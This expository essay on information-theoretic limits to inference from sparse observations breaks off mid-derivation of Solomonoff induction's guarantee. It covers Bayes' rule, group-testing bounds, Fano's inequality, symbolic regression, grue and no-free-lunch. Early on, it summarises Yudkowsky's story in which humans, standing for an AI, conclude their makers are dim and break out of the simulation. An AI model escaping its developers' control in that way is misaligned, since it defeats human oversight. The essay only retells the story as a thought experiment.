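# Information-theoretic limits on what an intelligence can infer from sparse observations

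## What is claimed, and how is information measured?

How much a reasoner can learn from a small amount of data is a question in statistics, the philosophy of science and information theory (the mathematics of measuring uncertainty). Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because some of them believe that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, could work out the laws of physics from a few frames of video. The answer depends on what the frames contain, how many rival explanations there are, what the reasoner assumed at the start and how much computing it can do.

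The best-known version of the claim is in *That Alien Message*, an essay in the form of a short story, published on 22 May 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one every 1005 milliseconds, each by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as binary digits and soon notice that each group of 32 digits resembles the one before it, and that the whole pattern approximately repeats after 16,384 digits. That suggests a grid with 512 cells to a row. The flickering stops after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 digits, about a month and a half after it began.

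After years of work, the humans have two main theories. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a simple rule-driven computation on cells. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 digits fit the projection theory but none of the leading automata. Physicists then write equations for how the objects move. The third grid is the first to carry information about accelerations, and it forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted. Much later, the humans conclude that the senders are rather dim beings who run Earth's universe as a simulation, and break out of it. The humans stand for an AI and the senders for its makers.

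Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his sensory data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam, reasoning by the rules of probability, would invent general relativity (Einstein's 1915 theory, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time) by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but still "under direct consideration". The superintelligence might need only one frame, if it showed a bent blade of grass.

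The people in the story already know a lot, including calculus, vector spaces and a working physics of their own. Yudkowsky thinks this matters less than it seems, because mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional space projected onto a flat grid would have invented vector spaces anyway. Caledonian, a commenter on the essay, replied that minds like Einstein's can function only because they have learned from a rich environment since birth.

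Yudkowsky accepts that inference has limits and lists three. One more binary digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message cannot convey more than its compressed version. A digit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner thinks probable. He argues that these limits lie far above anything the story's physicists achieve, let alone real ones, and that people wrongly imagine a bound of familiar size when they hear "bounded". He takes the ceiling to be Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will not come close to using its data efficiently.

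### Inventing, ranking, relying

"Would invent general relativity" could mean at least three things. The reasoner might think of the theory and write down its equations as one candidate among others. It might have reason, from the data, to rank the theory above most of its rivals. Or it might be sure enough of the theory to rely on it, for example by building a device that would fail if the theory were false.

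The essay's wording mostly supports invention, plus a modest amount of ranking. General relativity is under consideration, probably behind Newtonian mechanics. Yudkowsky gives a similar sequence in *Changing the Definition of Science* (2008), where the superintelligence sees one apple fall, generalises to Newton's laws, dislikes their action at a distance, looks for something more local and ends by considering that general relativity "might be worth testing". This means it can't yet rely on the theory. But the same paragraph opens with the broader claim that such a mind could reach correct conclusions from enormously less data than a human scientist needs, so readers understandably took him to mean more.

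One of those readers was the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, who published a long critique in 2023, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In it, titotal disputes two claims. The first is that after three frames of the apple and nothing else, the superintelligence would give high probability to Newtonian mechanics, including Newtonian gravity, the theory that masses attract with a force proportional to their product and to the inverse square of their distance. The second is that after one frame of the apple and one of grass, it would give a "decently high likelihood" to general relativity. Both claims are about how the machine would rank hypotheses. titotal acknowledges a weaker reading, on which the machine invents the equations while playing with mathematics, but sets it aside because the phrase "dominant hypothesis" implies deduction and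 commenters seemed to take the passage that way. A monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equation, titotal points out, but what matters is whether anyone could rely on the knowledge to achieve things.

So the two are partly arguing about different claims. On general relativity, titotal attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. On Newton the gap is smaller, since Yudkowsky does seem to expect Newtonian mechanics to be the leading hypothesis, though "mechanics" may mean only the laws of motion and not the inverse-square law of gravity. titotal's objections about what a webcam can register still matter for anyone defending the stronger claim.

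### Eight coins

A small example can introduce the few tools needed to measure how far apart these readings are. Eight coins look alike, but seven are fair and one lands heads three times in four. The task is to find the biased one.

There are eight hypotheses, one per coin, and together they form the hypothesis space. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before anyone has flipped anything. With nothing to tell the coins apart, it is 1/8 for each. Now flip coin 5, and suppose that it lands heads. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the result actually observed: 3/4 if coin 5 is the biased one, and 1/2 if any other coin is. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the result. In odds form it reads:

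posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds on coin 5 are 1 to 7. The likelihood ratio is 3/4 divided by 1/2, or 1.5. The posterior odds are therefore 1.5 to 7, which is a probability of 3/17, or 17.6%.

Statisticians take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio because adding over many flips is easier than multiplying. A base-2 logarithm gives the evidence in bits. A head provides 0.58 bits in favour of coin 5, and a tail, with a ratio of 1/2, provides exactly 1 bit against it.

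| Result of flipping coin 5 | Likelihood ratio | Evidence (bits) | Probability that coin 5 is the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips yet | 1 | 0 | 12.5% |
| One head | 1.5 | +0.58 | 17.6% |
| One tail | 0.5 | −1 | 6.7% |
| Five heads in a row | 7.6 | +2.9 | 52% |
| 75 heads and 25 tails | about 480,000 | +18.9 | over 99.99% |

If coin 5 is the biased one, it will still land tails a quarter of the time, and each tails is evidence against it being biased. So the average gain is only 0.19 bits per flip.

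A bit also measures uncertainty. Learning which of two equally probable possibilities holds yields 1 bit. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) illustrates this by showing that ruling out half of the probability mass yields 1 bit and ruling out half of the remainder yields another. Entropy is the average information gained by learning the full answer. For hypotheses with probabilities p, it is the sum of p × log₂(1/p), which is 3 bits for eight equally probable hypotheses.

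This makes Yudkowsky's first limit precise and shows why he wrote "expected". Suppose an honest informant will answer one yes-or-no question. "Is it one of coins 1 to 4?" removes half of the candidates whatever the answer, so it always yields 1 bit. A yes to "Is it coin 5?" would identify the coin and yield 3 bits, but seven times in eight the answer is no, which yields 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits. The limit of 1 bit applies to the average yield of any yes-or-no question, so a single lucky answer can exceed it.

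### What a digit holds and what it tells

A coin flip is a much weaker clue than the informant's answer, which at least addresses the question. Mutual information measures the strength of such clues as the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. It equals the entropy of the second quantity before the first is observed, minus its average entropy afterwards. One flip of coin 5 takes up one binary digit in the record, but its mutual information with the identity of the biased coin is only about 0.02 bits, because the randomness of the flip takes up nearly all of the digit. The word "bit" refers to both the digit and the unit of information. *A visual introduction to information theory* distinguishes them by comparing the digit to a one-litre bottle, which may hold only half a litre of water.

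We would learn nothing about the eight coins by flipping a ninth from someone's pocket. This is Yudkowsky's third limit, though "correlation" is slightly the wrong word for it, because two quantities can have zero correlation in the usual statistical sense and still depend on each other. Their mutual information is zero only when they are independent.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general result that, on average, observing an output never increases uncertainty about the input. But a single observation can increase it. For example, after five heads from coin 5 the entropy has fallen to 2.35 bits, and a tail on the next flip raises it to 2.76 bits.

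A different instrument can greatly change the result, even if the person using it is no cleverer than the person flipping coins. Suppose the biased coin is also slightly heavier than the rest, and a balance is available. The first weighing compares three coins with three others. If one side sinks, the second weighing compares two of the three coins on that side; if the pans balance, it compares the two coins left over. These two weighings always identify the coin, and so provide the full 3 bits. *Solution to the Counterfeit Coin Problem and its Generalization* (2010) uses entropy to analyze this old family of puzzles.

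For the same reason, the story's figure of 4,194,304 digits measures only the length of the message. The amount of information those digits carry about the laws of the senders' universe is a separate, smaller number. The same distinction applies to the pixels in a webcam frame.

### Description length

Yudkowsky's second limit, about redundant messages, needs one more quantity. Suppose each of the eight coins is flipped 100 times and the results are written as 800 binary digits. Coin 5 gives 75 heads and every other coin gives 50. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more probable results, using log₂(1/p) bits for a result with probability p. Stating in advance that coin 5 is the biased one takes 3 bits, but its flips can then be encoded in 81 bits instead of 100, so the whole record takes 784 bits. Naming coin 2 by mistake would make the record 824 bits, longer than the 800 needed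 without naming any coin.

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and the data encoded using it. If naming the hypothesis takes log₂(1/prior) bits and encoding the data takes log₂(1/likelihood) bits, then by Bayes' rule the hypothesis with the shortest description length has the highest posterior probability.

Description length also explains why everyone in the story regards some scientists' complex models as probably worthless, even though they fit the whole first grid closely. A model with enough adjustable detail can fit anything, but the detail takes bits to write down. If it takes as many bits as it saves, the modeller has found no regularity. The civilisation runs a practical version of this check by showing bright students only the first 32 rows and scoring their models on the other 224.

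### How far apart the readings are

In the coin example, the three readings require different amounts of evidence. Thinking of the hypothesis that coin 5 is the biased one takes no flips. Ranking it first takes a single head, which raises its probability to 17.6%, against 11.8% for each rival, so it is still probably false. Relying on it, if 99% is good enough, takes 9.4 bits of evidence, or about 50 flips on average. "Dominant hypothesis" could describe a probability of either 17.6% or 99%, which is one reason the dispute over the apple is hard to state precisely.

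Yudkowsky argues that the distance is usually much shorter than this. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) he considers a pool of 100 million candidate theories. Picking out the right one takes about 27 bits of evidence, whether by hunch or by formal proof, since the brain process behind a hunch also has to get its information from somewhere. Anyone whose attention settles on the correct theory must therefore already hold about 27 bits. It would be an odd coincidence to hold exactly enough to notice the theory and no more, so Einstein probably had grounds for near certainty when he first wrote down his equations. Yudkowsky repeats the point in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). If the argument carried over to the webcam, inventing general relativity would nearly amount to knowing it was true.

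The argument seems not to carry over to a superintelligence, because it is about a thinker who can attend to one theory at a time. By Yudkowsky's own figures, a test worth 20 bits cuts the 100 million candidates to about a hundred, so a reasoner with room for a hundred theories needs only those 20 bits to have the true one among them, and a reasoner with room for all 100 million needs no evidence. A superintelligence is supposed to have a great deal of room. It could therefore have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame with very little evidence, and this would show correspondingly little about what it had learned from the apple.

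## How many observations does it take to single out a law?

A reasoner that can consider 100 million theories, the number in Yudkowsky's argument about Einstein, can have the true one on its list without any evidence. But it needs data to identify which theory is true, and a simple counting argument sets a minimum on the amount.

### Counting the possible records

Suppose that M hypotheses are equally probable and that the data arrive as a record of k binary digits. There are 2^k possible records, and for each of them the reasoner will name one hypothesis. A given record adds to the chance of success only if the hypothesis named for it is true, which has probability 1/M, and if that hypothesis then produces this very record, which has probability at most 1. So each record contributes at most 1/M, and all of them together contribute at most 2^k/M:

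probability of naming the right hypothesis ≤ 2^k / M

The bound does not depend on how the reasoner gets from the record to an answer, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a student. With 100 million theories, 10 binary digits allow a success rate of at most 0.001%, 20 digits allow at most 1%, and 26 allow at most 67%. With 27 or more digits, the bound no longer limits the success rate.

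The result comes from work on group testing, a method that Robert Dorfman proposed for finding soldiers with syphilis. A laboratory pools blood from several men, and one test shows whether anyone in the pool has the infection. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge proved the counting bound for this problem in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013). One of their cases has 10 infected people among 500, which leaves about 2.5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of infected people, or 67.7 bits of uncertainty. Sixty tests can therefore identify the right set at most 0.5% of the time. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) points out that the bound holds even if the laboratory chooses each pool based on earlier results. The same limit applies to a reasoner who can choose each observation after seeing the previous ones.

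The bound is nearly attainable, at least when someone can choose which pools to test. A procedure by the mathematician Frank Hwang, which picks pools that have about an even chance of testing positive, always finds the 10 people within 78 tests.

The argument extends to a reasoner who lists L candidates instead of giving one answer. The chance that the truth is on the list is at most L × 2^k/M. With 10 binary digits and a list of 100 candidates, this bound is 0.1%.

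Everything so far has assumed equal priors. With unequal priors, the success rate can be as high as the total prior probability of the 2^k most probable hypotheses, a version of the bound that *Strong converses for group testing in the finite blocklength regime* (2015) uses. If 1,000 of the 100 million theories shared 90% of the probability equally, ten binary digits could be enough to name the right theory 90% of the time. The average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer can't be lower than the entropy of the prior, a standard result that *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) takes as its starting point. In this example, the entropy is 12 bits instead of 27. A defender of the webcam claim could reasonably say that a superintelligence would begin with a lopsided prior like this, though it might not favour the right theories.

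### Why a single bit can sometimes do far more

Yudkowsky's rule that one more binary digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability follows from a short calculation. Suppose that every hypothesis predicts a definite answer to some yes-or-no question, and that the hypotheses predicting "yes" hold a share p of the probability. A yes comes with probability p and eliminates the other 1 − p. A no comes with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The average share eliminated is therefore

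p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest when p is 1/2, and is then exactly 1/2. Hypotheses that predict only odds lose weight instead of dropping out, so the answer does less.

As with the question about coin 5, a surprising answer can eliminate much more probability than average. If the probability p of a yes is one in a thousand, a yes eliminates 99.9% of the probability, but the average elimination is only 0.2%. The counting bound holds despite such lucky answers because it averages over the hypotheses.

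A test yields little information on average when one outcome is much more likely than the other. *The capacity of Bernoulli nonadaptive group testing* (2015) therefore gets the full bit per test only from designs in which the two outcomes are equally probable. Someone watching a webcam has little control over how probable each outcome is. Nearly every serious theory of gravity predicts that an apple will fall, so seeing it fall rules out very little. Any useful evidence has to come from the details of how it falls.

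### Noisy readings

Real instruments make errors. Suppose that each yes-or-no reading is wrong one time in ten, at random. A reader who also knew which readings were wrong could correct them and get a full bit from each. Supplying that knowledge would take, on average, as many bits per reading as the entropy of the error itself, so the reading is worth what is left over. For an error rate e this is

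capacity = 1 − e log₂(1/e) − (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))

The capacity is the largest mutual information that a reading can have with the fact it reports. It falls quickly as the error rate rises, from 0.92 bits at 1% error to 0.53 at 10%, 0.03 at 40%, and zero at 50%, where the reading is no better than a coin toss.

Singling out one of 100 million theories takes 26.6 bits, or 27 yes-or-no questions if every answer is correct. If 10% of the answers are wrong, it takes about 50. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) cites results showing that, for the task of locating a number in a sorted list, this many questions is both necessary and sufficient on average, apart from an extra amount that matters relatively less as the list grows. Asking each of the 27 questions three times and taking the majority answer is much worse. It uses 81 questions, and each majority is still wrong 2.8% of the time, so all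 27 are right less than half the time. Efficient strategies choose each question based on how doubtful the earlier answers are.

For noisy data in general the standard tool is Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it through the uncertainty that remains once the reasoner has named a hypothesis. One could resolve that uncertainty in two steps. Asking whether the named hypothesis is right costs at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, finding out which of the others is right costs at most log₂M bits, and this second step is necessary only as often as the reasoner errs. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + (probability of error) × log₂M. It is also at least log₂M − I, where I is the mutual information between the data and the hypothesis. Putting the two together gives

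probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂M

If 500 binary readings each have a 40% error rate and the errors are independent, the information in the readings can't exceed the sum of their capacities, which is 14.5 bits. Fano's inequality then shows that a reasoner choosing among 100 million theories will name the wrong one at least 42% of the time. The counting bound doesn't help here, because 500 binary digits could in principle distinguish far more than 100 million theories.

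The true failure rate is probably much higher, because Fano's inequality is often loose when the data are finite, as Scarlett and Cevher acknowledge. For the 500 people and 60 tests, a Fano-type bound limits the success rate to at most 89%, while the counting bound of Baldassini and colleagues limits it to 0.5%. It is best to use both, the counting bound for short, clean records and the Fano bound for long, noisy ones.

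### How a large file can hold few bits

An uncompressed high-definition video frame contains about 50 million bits. If each bit answered a well-chosen yes-or-no question about physics, one frame could single out a law from more candidates than anyone could write down. The counting bound alone therefore does not refute the webcam claim, which depends on how many of those bits help distinguish between the candidate laws.

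Under the data-processing inequality, if a law influences a record and a reasoner calculates something from the record alone, the result can't have more mutual information with the law than the record has. This is because anyone who holds the record could repeat the calculation, so the result gives them no new evidence.

This limit applies even to a superintelligence, which can't add information to three frames by thinking harder about them. But it may extract information that a weaker reasoner would miss, and the inequality doesn't measure how much of the available information human scientists normally use. Yudkowsky complains that they use very little, and the inequality doesn't contradict him. Knowledge from elsewhere also counts as part of the record, so a machine that has read a physics library has more than three frames to reason from.

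The inequality also applies to what happens before the data reach the reasoner. Suppose that the rival laws differ only in where they place one spot of light, and that the camera can distinguish 1,000 positions. Because the law affects the picture only through the spot's position, the picture holds at most log₂1,000, or about 10, bits of information about the law, even if the file is six megabytes. The rest of the file describes the wallpaper, the lighting and the random noise of the sensor, none of which depends on the law.

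Three such pictures could provide up to 30 bits, enough in principle to choose among 100 million theories, but only if the theories' predictions were spread evenly over the billion possible combinations of three positions. Most theories of motion worth considering predict smooth paths that lie close together, and the pictures can't distinguish between two theories that put the spot in the same three places.

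More pixels can even make the problem harder if the reasoner assumes nothing about what pictures are like. *Probabilistic Models, Compressible Interactions, and Neural Coding* gives the example of an image of 100 black or white pixels. There are about 10³⁰ such images, so an unrestricted hypothesis about how images arise is a list of 10³⁰ probabilities, one for each image. No amount of observation could fill in this list directly. Physicists avoid this problem by considering only a tiny, highly structured set of hypotheses, such as laws that fit on one line.

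### Recovering a known equation

*Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2023) uses known equations to test how much data a reasoner needs if it restricts itself to short equations. The researchers took an equation in two variables, chose values for the variables at random between −2 and 2, calculated the results and added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. They made 40 datasets for each noise level, with 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 points per dataset. They wanted to know whether someone who saw only the points could identify the form of the equation among all possible ones.

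They searched for rivals with the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that members of the same group had built earlier. It stores each equation as a tree of operations and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as swapping a plus for a times, adding a term or replacing a branch. It accepts or rejects each change by a random rule that makes it visit equations in proportion to their posterior probability. Under the prior, each operation appears about as often as it does in a collection of real equations. Before any data, the most probable equation under this prior has no operations, for example "y is constant".

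The group scores each equation by its description length, measured in nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of the bit, about 1.44 bits). The researchers call the true equation learnable from a dataset if the program finds no equation with a shorter description length. If it does find one, a false equation scores better than the true one, and a reasoner with no other information cannot tell that it is false.

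For one equation with 100 points, the true form always ranked first when the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.6. Above that, rival equations ranked first on some datasets, and above 2 they did so on nearly all of them. The program almost never visited the trivial equations at noise below 2, but above about 3 it visited little else. In every case, the fraction of datasets from which the equation could be learned fell abruptly as noise rose, and with larger datasets the drop came at higher noise. The researchers compare this drop to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

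"Learnable" here means only that the true equation ranks first. Its probability may still be below one half, like that of coin 5 after a single head. The test may also slightly overstate what is learnable, since a search by random steps can miss an equation that would have ranked above the true one.

The program's predictions for new points were mostly as good as the noise allowed, whether or not the equation was learnable. They were worst in the transition between the two cases. At high noise, choosing the wrong equation hardly matters for prediction, because the measurement error is much larger than the difference between the equations' predictions. At low noise, the program finds the right equation and its predictions keep improving as the noise falls, while those of a small neural network trained on the same points stop improving. Someone could therefore safely rely on a prediction within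 the range of the original points without knowing the law behind it. The new points came from that same range, so the result gives no reason to trust a wrong equation outside it.

### Where the change happens

The researchers also derived a formula for the noise level at which the true equation stops being learnable. They simplified the problem to a choice between two candidates, the true equation and a constant.

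Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, v the variance of the true signal over the range sampled and N the number of points. A constant leaves both the noise and the signal unexplained, with a total variance of s² + v. The true equation leaves only s². Using the true equation therefore shortens the encoding of the data by (N/2) ln(1 + v/s²) nats. But it takes more nats to write down. Call the difference in prior description length the complexity gap, G. Each parameter costs a further (1/2) ln N, and the true equation has q parameters where the constant has one. The two candidates tie when

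(N/2) ln(1 + v/s²) = G + ((q − 1)/2) ln N

and solving for s gives the largest tolerable noise:

s = √[ v / (e^(2G/N) × N^((q−1)/N) − 1) ]

The saving per point, (1/2) ln(1 + v/s²), is also the expression for the capacity of a reading with Gaussian noise. The readings can therefore single out the equation only if their combined capacity is at least the number of nats needed to specify it.

The table gives the largest tolerable noise for three-parameter equations with complexity gaps of 5, 20 and 40 nats, when the signal has variance 1. At a gap of 20 nats, the constant starts out about 500 million times as probable as the equation. With 100 points, the equation's total penalty is 24.6 nats (35 bits) larger than the constant's, so each point has to supply an average of 0.35 bits in the equation's favor.

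| Points | Bits each point must supply (20-nat gap) | Largest noise, 20-nat gap | Largest noise, 5-nat gap | Largest noise, 40-nat gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

A few observations can be enough to learn an equation if they are very precise. With 10 points, the noise must be no more than about a ninth of the signal. With 1,000 points, the equation can be learnable even if the noise is four times as large as the signal. As the number of points grows without limit, the true equation becomes learnable at any finite noise level.

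The last two columns show how much the tolerable noise depends on the prior. Raising the gap from 5 nats to 40 cuts it by a factor of 38 with 10 points, but only by a factor of 2 with 1,000. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) explains why. The evidence from the data grows in proportion to the number of points while the prior stays fixed, so the prior eventually stops mattering, unless it assigned the true equation zero probability. With sparse data the prior still matters, so what a superintelligence could infer from a handful of observations depends largely on its prior.

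The formula gives an upper bound on the noise at which the true equation can be learned. Above that bound, the equation cannot be learned because even a constant beats it, but another rival may overtake it at lower noise. In the experiments, the true equation became unlearnable close to the bound. When the researchers divided the noise by the predicted threshold, the results for both of their main equations and all dataset sizes fell on a single curve. Their smallest datasets had 25 points, so the 10-point row extends the formula beyond what they tested. The formula shouldn't be used for three points, because it relies on the data to determine the parameters fairly closely.

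Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues write that beyond the threshold no method can learn the true equation. This holds for reasoners who start from the given prior and have only the data to go on. The claim concerns which equation such a reasoner has grounds to prefer. It does not rule out correct guesses, since a program that always answered "inverse-square law" would be right whenever that was the true law, however noisy the data. A physicist who knows that energy is conserved, or that the two sides of an equation must have the same units, starts from a different prior and has a different threshold.

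### Laws of motion

The equations in that experiment relate quantities that the observer measures directly. Laws of motion are harder to infer because they concern rates of change, and a camera records only positions. The observer can estimate each rate by subtracting successive positions, but the difference is small and contains the errors of both readings.

Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, tested how estimating rates of change from noisy data affects the search for a law. They generated noisy records from two known systems, the logistic equation for a growing population and the Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey. When they estimated the rates by subtraction, even low levels of noise made the true equations unlearnable. Smoothing the estimates helped at higher noise but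 sometimes did harm at low noise, because smoothed data look more reliable than they are and the program then fits the remaining noise. The best approach was to calculate the whole path implied by a candidate equation and compare it with the recorded values, without estimating rates. This recovered the true equations up to high noise levels, and in some cases from only tens of points.

The records were the same in each case, so the difference came entirely from what the researchers did with them. Subtracting and smoothing the raw positions discarded information about the law, which illustrates the data-processing inequality. The result also gives Yudkowsky some support, since a better reasoner got more from the same data.

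One program's failure to find an equation is poor evidence that the data are insufficient. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) compares programs on fourteen standard problems about systems that change over time. Without noise, a program called Operon recovers the right equation in 86.4% of attempts, and the paper's own system, RASR, in 99.3%. With 10% noise, Operon drops to 5.0% and RASR only to 65.0%, so the noisy data were still sufficient in most of the attempts where Operon failed.

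Programs can also find laws that aren't there. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from a constant, 31, plus noise, and gave them to PySR, a widely used equation-finding program, with its default settings. In all twelve combinations of noise level and dataset size, including 1,000 points with very little noise, PySR returned something more complicated than a constant. The Bayesian machine scientist returned the constant every time, though it had an advantage because its prior favours constants most. A neat equation from a short record is therefore weak evidence of a law until one knows how readily the same method would produce an equation from noise.

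### Many equations that fit equally well

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues noticed that, near the threshold, the best equation often had a shorter description length than both the true equation and a constant. According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, when the noise is low, the equations that score nearly as well as the best one all resemble the true equation, so it makes little difference which of them one picks. Close to the threshold, a varied set of equations score about equally and describe the same data in incompatible ways. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one crime. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that this seems to be the normal situation with real data.

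More or better observations of the same kind would shrink such a set, but they would not distinguish between rival laws that predict the same data.

Preferring simplicity may not help much in finding the true law. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise creates large Rashomon sets, and that a large set will tend to include models that are both simple and accurate. This helps someone who only wants a usable model, but it also means that under enough noise one should more or less expect to find a simple equation that fits well, whether or not it is true.

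Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend keeping the whole collection of equations and averaging their predictions, weighting each equation by its posterior probability. A superintelligence could presumably keep a much larger collection than their program does. It could act on a prediction the equations agree on without knowing which equation is true. If they disagree, the best it could do with the same data is report how the probability is divided among them.

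## Where does the prior come from, and how much does it decide?

With only a few observations, a reasoner's conclusions depend heavily on its prior. The prior can't come from the observations themselves, because any set of observations fits many generalisations equally well. David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century when he asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Nelson Goodman sharpened it in the twentieth with an invented colour.

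### Grue

An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first dug up in 2100.

Both hypotheses give the same probability to every observation made before the date. The likelihood ratio is 1, so each new emerald provides 0 bits of evidence for one over the other, and after a million emeralds the odds still equal the prior odds.

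Whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in grue's definition doesn't show that grue is artificial. Goodman made this point by defining a partner, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" as "grue if observed before 2100, and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of green would mention a date. The two sets of definitions have the same form, so nothing in their logic makes green the more natural property.

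Hypotheses like this are easy to build in physics. "General relativity holds until 2100 and fails afterwards" fits every measurement that general relativity fits. Nobody takes it seriously, and I doubt anyone should, but we can't reject it based on those measurements.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert, an American physicist and computer scientist, proved theorems that extend the point to every method of learning from examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind good or bad, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Suppose that a learner has tasted six of the kinds and all six were bad. Four rules fit that experience:

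| Rule | Seventh bowl | Eighth bowl | Mistakes if the learner predicts "both bad" | Mistakes if the learner predicts "both good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad | bad | 0 | 2 |
| B | bad | good | 1 | 1 |
| C | good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| D | good | good | 2 | 0 |
| Average | half say good | half say good | 1 | 1 |

Each untasted bowl is good under two of the four rules and bad under the other two. A learner who expects more bad oatmeal is wrong half the time on average, and so is a learner who expects good oatmeal next.

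The general theorem is that all learners have the same average error on cases they haven't seen, if every possible rule counts equally. Wolpert (2020) gives an example in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Two scientists test the same collection of learning methods on held-back data. One adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the method that did worst. Averaged equally over all possible rules, the two scientists have the same error on unseen cases.

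Giving all 256 rules equal probability is a strong assumption, even though it looks modest. It makes the eight labels as independent as eight tosses of a fair coin, so the mutual information between the tasted bowls and the untasted ones is zero. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the uniform distribution can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Wolpert uses it to show that a learner's success depends on how well its preferences match the problems it meets, and he doesn't recommend it as a prior either.

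A prior can affect inference through the hypotheses it excludes as well as the weights it assigns. This is why the flips in the earlier eight-coin example were informative even though all eight hypotheses had the same prior. The list included only hypotheses on which exactly one coin is biased, always to the same degree, and that restriction linked past flips to future ones.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A superintelligence that learned this way would also need an inductive bias.

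### Every program at once

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Yudkowsky treats this method, now called Solomonoff induction, as the upper limit on what any intelligence could infer, so its details matter for the webcam claim.

Its measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a fixed universal computer (a machine that can run any program). A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

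Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of binary digits one at a time. Its hypotheses are programs that take the digits so far and give a probability for the next one. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. The prediction is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities. When the next digit arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to that digit, then rescales the weights.

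Three programs are enough to show the method at work. The lengths here are invented, and the record is a run of 1s.

| Program | Length | At the start | After two 1s | After ten 1s | After twenty 1s | If a 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin for each digit | 3 bits | 79.9% | 49.8% | 0.4% | under 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Always 1 | 5 bits | 20.0% | 49.8% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 0% |
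| 1 for the first twenty digits, then 0 | 12 bits | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 99.98% |

The third program is a version of grue. It predicts the first twenty digits as well as "always 1" does, so the odds stay at 128 to 1 in favor of "always 1", which is 2 to the power of the 7-bit difference in length. Solomonoff induction gives grue a lower prior probability without refuting it, and the odds change only after a digit for which the two programs make different predictions.

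### The guarantee

As in the earlier discussion of description length, encoding a digit takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that digit. Guessing by coin toss gives each digit probability 1/2, so each takes exactly 1 bit.

The probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a whole record is a weighted sum over all the programs. One of them is the shortest program for the true process, with length K and weight 2^−K. The sum is therefore at least 2^−K times the probability that the true process gives to the record. Taking logarithms,

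total cost of Solomonoff induction ≤ total cost of the true process + K

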